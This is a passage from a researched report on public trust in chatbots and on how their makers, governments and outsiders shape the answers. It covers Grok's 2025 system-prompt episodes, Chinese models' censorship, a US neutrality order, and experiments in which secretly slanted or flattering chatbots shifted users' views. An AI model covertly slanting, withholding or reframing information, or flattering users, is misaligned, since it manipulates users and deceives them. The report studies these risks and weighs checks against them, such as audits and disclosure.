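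The jury example applies best to factual questions, such as whether a tax cut raised revenue. Voters who agree on the answer may still vote differently because they want different things.

### Feeling more certain

In the Global Dialogues, 44.5% of participants said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, and 4.8% said they felt less certain. Participants said social media was about three times as likely as AI to make them doubt their beliefs. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that AI reinforces beliefs more strongly than social media does.

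The figures don't show whether people became too certain. Someone who suspects that a news story is false and then reads good evidence against it should feel more certain. Someone who changes their mind and feels confident in the new belief might also answer "more certain", even though AI didn't reinforce their original belief. People also can't know how certain they would have become without AI. The difference between AI and social media may reflect how people use them, since they may ask a chatbot to explain something but see other people arguing on social media.

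Enthusiasm for AI may also affect such answers. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. The odds of reporting a larger gain in political knowledge were 2.4 times as high for daily chatbot users as for people who rarely or never used chatbots. The daily users may have learned more because they were better at using the tool, or they may simply have given it more credit.

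Chatbots could still plausibly reinforce what users already believe. "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world," the researcher Rafael Batista told NPR. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering chatbots made people more certain they were right in personal disputes. But Costello and colleagues used a chatbot to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, so the effect depends partly on whether the chatbot agrees with its user.

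Summerfield and colleagues write that a personalised chatbot could shield people from opposing political views, but one trained to be even-handed could show them more views than social media does. They add that researchers have begun to question whether online "filter bubbles" make people more partisan.

Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbots and search had similar effects on "extremism", but they counted only opinions that crossed the middle of the scale. A person who moved from mild agreement to complete agreement would have counted as unchanged, so the experiments can't show whether chatbots strengthen views people already hold. A better test would measure people's confidence and accuracy on questions with known answers, before and after they used a chatbot, and compare them with a control group. Reinforcement would be harmful if confidence rose more than accuracy did.

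### Does chatbot use lower trust in institutions?

People who ask a chatbot instead of a newspaper or a government office might gradually lose trust in those institutions, or people who already distrust institutions might turn to chatbots. A single survey would show the same correlation in either case, and a third factor such as age might also produce it.

Recent American trends offer little support for the idea that chatbots are the main cause of distrust. According to AP-NORC, daily chatbot use rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Trust in federal agencies swung much more over the same period, in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, as the presidency changed hands. A five-point rise in daily chatbot use could hardly explain those swings.

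In Luettgau and colleagues' main experiment, using a chatbot instead of search made no clear difference to trust either. But participants spent less than 20 minutes on research, and if chatbots do displace institutions, it would probably take months or years. The researchers also combined statements about politicians, the media, experts, the internet and AI into one measure. If chatbots had raised trust in AI and lowered trust in politicians, the two changes could have cancelled out.

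The evidence that distrust drives people to chatbots is also weak, and some people who distrust politicians seem to distrust every source. In the Caucus AI poll, 56% of independents, the most cynical group, said that neither candidates nor AI gave accurate information. Independents were also the least open to using chatbots, with 68% saying they were very unlikely to use one to learn about candidates, compared with 60% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

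Pollsters could interview the same people repeatedly, as Pew's panel already allows, to see whether chatbot use or distrust of institutions comes first. Researchers could test this more convincingly by giving a random half of several thousand non-users a free chatbot subscription and some training, then comparing the two groups' trust in institutions a year later.

### What people miss by avoiding chatbots

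Distrust has drawbacks too. In the Caucus AI poll, 58% of registered voters said they were very unlikely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. How much they lose depends on what they do instead. Luettgau and colleagues' results suggest that those who use a search engine lose a couple of minutes and little or no knowledge.

Voters who avoid chatbots may lose more if they would otherwise rely on a long official document, or on nothing at all. California's 2024 voter guide ran to 144 pages. In Ash and colleagues' study, only 54% of people who had received the guide said they usually or always read it, and 44% found it clear. When participants could look into other ballot measures, those offered the chatbot BallotBot were 73% more likely to do so than those offered the guide. A voter who refused to use such a chatbot might therefore vote on several measures without knowing the details.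 However, BallotBot drew on a single official document, and an ordinary chatbot that searches the whole web may deserve less trust.

AP-NORC found that the share of Americans who say it is easy to find out how to cast a ballot fell from 63% in 2024 to 54% in 2026. A chatbot could direct some of the people who don't find it easy to the right official page, but few people have used AI for this or plan to.

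People can also see a chatbot's answer and ignore it. Summerfield and colleagues describe one study in which ChatGPT's verdicts on whether content was true did not affect whether people believed or shared it. In another, an early version of ChatGPT agreed with human fact-checkers on about 70% of more than 20,000 news items. A source with that record is too unreliable to accept without question, but a reader with no other information would do better to give its verdicts some weight than to ignore them.

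## How much influence does public trust give to those who control the models?

Whoever controls a popular chatbot can probably shift many users' opinions a little without most of them objecting. In one experiment, a slanted chatbot led people to move about 8% of an imaginary city budget towards the other party's priorities, and nearly half of those who used one didn't recognise the slant. But chatbots are hard to steer precisely. Several attempts to change Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, became public within days and embarrassed the company. Omissions and changes of emphasis are harder to notice.

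### Who can change the answers

A company can shape its chatbot's answers at several points. It chooses the text the model learns from, then trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. Some companies also write down how the model should behave, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and train it to follow those rules. The company can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Changing a system prompt is quick and cheap because it requires no retraining.

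In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) retrained a model to take chosen positions on the political spectrum, using only a modest amount of politically slanted material.

Governments can restrict what models produce, set conditions for the models they buy, or censor the text that models learn from. People outside both government and the company that makes a model can publish text that the model learns from or finds when it searches the web. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found state-controlled media in training data. Such text can make a model's answers more favourable to the leaders those media promote. A government could therefore influence a foreign chatbot without asking its maker.

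Sometimes the owner invites outsiders to contribute. In June 2025, Musk asked users of X, his social network, for "politically incorrect" facts on which to train Grok. The replies included claims that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths and that Michelle Obama is a man, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

### One change, many users

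Control over a chatbot matters more when many people use it. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans in February 2026 which chatbots they ever use. The last column shows each figure divided by 49%, the share of adults who use any chatbot.

| Chatbot | Company | Share of adults | Approximate share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 44% | 90% |
| Gemini | Google | 24% | 49% |
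| Copilot | Microsoft | 17% | 35% |
| Meta AI | Meta | 14% | 29% |
| Grok | xAI | 8% | 16% |
| Claude | Anthropic | 6% | 12% |
| Character.ai | Character.AI | 3% | 6% |

These shares count people, so someone who asked Gemini a single question counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Still, one change to ChatGPT could reach about nine in ten American chatbot users. The shares of adults add up to 116%, so the average chatbot user uses about 2.4 of these products (116/49). Many people could therefore compare answers.

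In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, which is more than the share who use chatbots. People who read these summaries haven't chosen the model that wrote them.

### What happened to Grok in 2025

Grok answers questions in public posts on X as well as in private chats, so outsiders can see many of its mistakes. When users asked it in February 2025 who spread the most misinformation on X, the "thought process" it displayed mentioned an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction.

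In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals and taxes. Musk had been promoting the unfounded claim that such a genocide was happening. According to Czopek, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Users noticed the problem because the answers had nothing to do with their questions. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

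Musk also complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Over the July 4 weekend, xAI instructed it to treat subjective media views as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reported that users noticed a shift to the right in Grok's answers within days. One answer described electing more Democrats as "detrimental".

Late on July 7, another update accidentally brought back old instructions, according to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). These included not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and reflecting the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led it to repeat the views of extremists who wrote to it. Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company later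 apologised, removed the old instructions and published a new system prompt.

xAI could change Grok's politics more quietly too. When a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

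To test the effect of such changes, the *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its system prompt. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a version for businesses, which ran without the system prompt's instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The system prompt therefore probably caused much of the slant.

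Musk's views could also affect Grok when nobody had told it to follow them. Grok 4, released that July, sometimes searched for his opinions before answering a controversial question. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* points out that the model's published system prompt didn't tell it to do this. xAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for its maker's. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

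### What Chinese models leave out

In China, the state sets political limits and leaves companies to enforce them. Under rules from 2023, a generative AI service must uphold "core socialist values", and one that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models, all now old, 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times.

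When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Unlike a refusal, a false answer doesn't show users that they need another source. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no worse than the American models on this measure, so inaccuracy is a less consistent sign of censorship than refusal.

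Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove regulation caused the refusals. But the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is an unlikely explanation. Censored training text can't fully explain the gap either, because asking in English reduced refusals by much less than the size of the gap.

Liu and colleagues tested how Chinese models responded when only the country named in a request changed. The models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place, which general caution wouldn't explain. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles earlier findings that Chinese censors have often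 tolerated criticism while removing posts that could lead people to gather.

Some censorship is harder to see than a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright on the topics tested, but its final answers could leave out or reframe sensitive material. The slant can also appear in answers about health, where users may not expect it. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek's answers about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province supported suppressing the protests of affected parents and justified restrictions on journalists.

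These limits can reach people who have never used a Chinese chatbot. Anyone can download an open model and build a product on it, and any restrictions the model learned in training come with it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and in other models trained on its output. But companies can retrain open models, and Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to get around.

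Western models also withhold political information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with questions about political figures and found refusals or omissions in Western, Chinese and Russian models alike. The restrictions mostly matched each company's domestic audience. Not every refusal is government censorship, since a company may refuse to discuss a politician because it fears errors or lawsuits, but either way the user doesn't get the information.

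### A neutrality rule for federal contracts

The United States government has tried to influence models as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and are politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks the terms and doesn't correct the problem can lose the contract and be charged for shutting the system down.

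The order leaves companies free to sell other models to the public, so it is far less restrictive than China's rules. In practice, it works largely as a disclosure requirement, because companies can meet the neutrality principle by showing agencies their system prompts, specifications or test results. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the later guidance bans no particular model and exempts national security systems and free open-source models. That guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies and create a way for staff to report biased output. It expires after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise. In May 2026, the Department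 of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) instructed the department's contracting staff on how to apply the guidance.

The order could still affect the public if companies find it easier to adjust one model for everyone than to keep a separate version for the government. The only "ideological dogma" the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion. A conservative slant would also break the neutrality rule, but the order as written directs officials to look for a progressive one.

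### Do models share their makers' politics?

Models from different parts of the world differ politically in expected ways, but there is weaker evidence that each model reflects its own company's politics. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people. Each model then rated, in a separate conversation, how positive its description was. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Chinese, Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders.

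Among American models, Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. But the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Buyl and colleagues did not measure the politics of the people who made the models or try to establish what caused the differences, so their title is too strong, at least for differences between American companies. The models date from 2024, before xAI's changes to Grok.

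Rozado gave 24 chatbots political tests in the same period and found that most scored left of centre. Their makers probably did not all intend this, and Musk was still complaining about Grok's progressive answers a year later. A political lean can come from the training text or from the people who rate answers, and it can influence users even if nobody planned it. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), three models expressed support for Joe Biden in conversations with American voters. After five exchanges, the voters leaned more towards him.

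### When people use a slanted chatbot

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans use GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, which they had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then proposed a final one. The table shows the average change between the two budgets among people whose chatbot favoured the other party.

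| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

Each group moved about 8.4% of the budget towards the other party's priorities. The table compares people's first and final budgets, so not all of this shift was due to the slant. When Fisher and colleagues compared these changes with those among users of the neutral chatbot, some differences for individual services were not statistically significant. The city was also hypothetical, so participants may have cared little about the result.

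In another task, people learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Their opinions again tended to shift toward the chatbot's slant. On subjects that liberals usually support, however, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because even the neutral one moved people to the left.

The chatbots used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different considerations. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about education and a more equitable society. All of these points can be true, so both chatbots might get full marks on a test of factual accuracy. A chatbot can therefore be highly reliable and still slant its users' decisions.

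Fifty-four per cent of the people who used a slanted chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased, though some may have guessed or suspected every chatbot of bias. Those who recognised the bias shifted their opinions about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI than most shifted less on some questions, but the groups were small and the evidence was weak.

Awareness of a chatbot's bias may still help. Fisher and colleagues asked about bias only after the conversations and didn't randomly assign people to notice it, so their results don't rule out a benefit. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's randomised experiment, the strongest warning about ChatGPT's bias cut the share of people who completely abandoned their original view from 34.4% to 22.1%. A warning before the conversation may help more than a suspicion that develops during it.

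People may also resist more on familiar issues. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that argued for raising or cutting defence spending. The chatbot arguing for an increase shifted people's views when it emphasised economic stability and national strength. Conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for cuts were more likely to reject its argument or change the subject, often to immigration or distrust of government.

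### Answers that carry advertisements

The owner of a trusted chatbot can also sell advertisers access to its users. In a January 2026 Ipsos online survey of 1,085 American adults, 63% said ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less (EMARKETER, *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI*, 2026). Respondents were predicting their own reactions, however, and many people who say they dislike ads keep using search engines that show them.

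Whether lower trust would be justified depends on what the advertiser buys. A company can show a labelled advertisement beside an answer about mattresses without changing the answer, but if a brand pays to be recommended first, the answer changes and the user may have no way of knowing. If visible advertisements reduce trust in a company, it has a reason to make sponsorship less visible, although users most need to know about hidden sponsorship.

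### Is the makers' power unchecked?

In *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, the Collective Intelligence Project argues that trust in "the product, not the producer" gives companies power without democratic oversight. People who distrust a company would normally be wary of its advice, but they may not think of a chatbot's answer as coming from the company. The project also argues that regulators look for harm in single answers, while a trusted adviser gains influence over months. In its Global Dialogues, 42.8% of participants used AI for emotional support or personal problems at least once a week. These users may be especially unlikely to see a chatbot as representing a company.

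*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites evidence that people are less resistant to opposing views from a chatbot because they see it as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them. Lower resistance would help a company that wanted to mislead people, although there is also preliminary evidence that hearing the other side from a chatbot reduces hostility towards that side.

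One reply is that someone usually catches a slant. The Grok cases support this up to a point, but they involved public posts and some absurd answers. Most chatbot conversations are private. An auditor also has to ask about the right subject. Suppose a slant affects a share s of all political questions, and an audit asks n questions chosen at random. Then

**chance that the audit includes an affected question = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ**

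If the slant affects 1% of questions, an audit of 41 questions has a 34% chance of including at least one of them, while an audit of 3,991 would almost certainly include several. The auditor would still have to recognise the answer as slanted.

Users can also switch chatbots, and the average American chatbot user already has more than one. But people switch because of a slant only if they notice it and mind it. Someone who likes a chatbot's politics has a reason to stay. Switching also does little to help users avoid a slant that rival models share, such as the left-of-centre lean that Rozado found in most of them.

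Models are hard to steer, which gives some protection against an owner with detailed political aims. This is less reassuring about accidents, as the Hitler posts showed. A company also doesn't need much precision to be effective. Fisher and colleagues moved people in the intended direction by giving models short instructions, and Chinese companies have made their models refuse many questions on forbidden subjects.

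The strongest reply is that this kind of influence is not new. Newspaper owners have long chosen which stories to print, and search companies decide which pages people see first. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Democracies have lived with influence of that size. But most readers know their newspaper's politics, whereas people of all parties may use the same chatbot, and each gets a different answer. Chatbots are therefore harder to check than newspapers, though not obviously harder than search engines, which also personalise results and keep their ranking methods secret.

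### Which checks would help?

Published instructions make it easier to find a deliberate slant. The *Times* could recreate Grok's earlier behaviour because it had the old system prompts. But publication is useful only if it is complete. Willison found that the line about offending "politically correct" people, which xAI blamed for the July posts, was missing from the company's published prompt history. He suggested publishing every new prompt automatically. Even a complete record wouldn't have explained why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, since no instruction told it to.

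Outside audits can find slants that come from training if auditors test the version the public uses. Someone who tested only xAI's product for businesses would have missed most of the slant in the public Grok. Auditors also have to decide what counts as neutral. Buyl and colleagues avoid that decision by comparing models with one another, which shows where the models differ but can't detect a slant they all share.

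Buyl and colleagues oppose laws that impose neutrality, because a government could abuse the power to define it. They would rather regulators require openness about design choices and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. Competition lets people switch chatbots when they discover a slant, but it won't necessarily produce balanced chatbots. Companies could compete by offering each political camp the answers it likes.

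A disclosure law seems the most promising addition, but its value depends on who receives the information. The American order gives federal buyers documents that the public may never see. China requires companies to register their algorithms with a regulator, which uses its power to enforce censorship. A law to protect users would require companies to publish every change to their system prompts, label paid recommendations and let independent researchers test the version the public uses. Researchers could then repeat the Grok test on ChatGPT, where a successful slant would reach more than five times as many Americans as on Grok.
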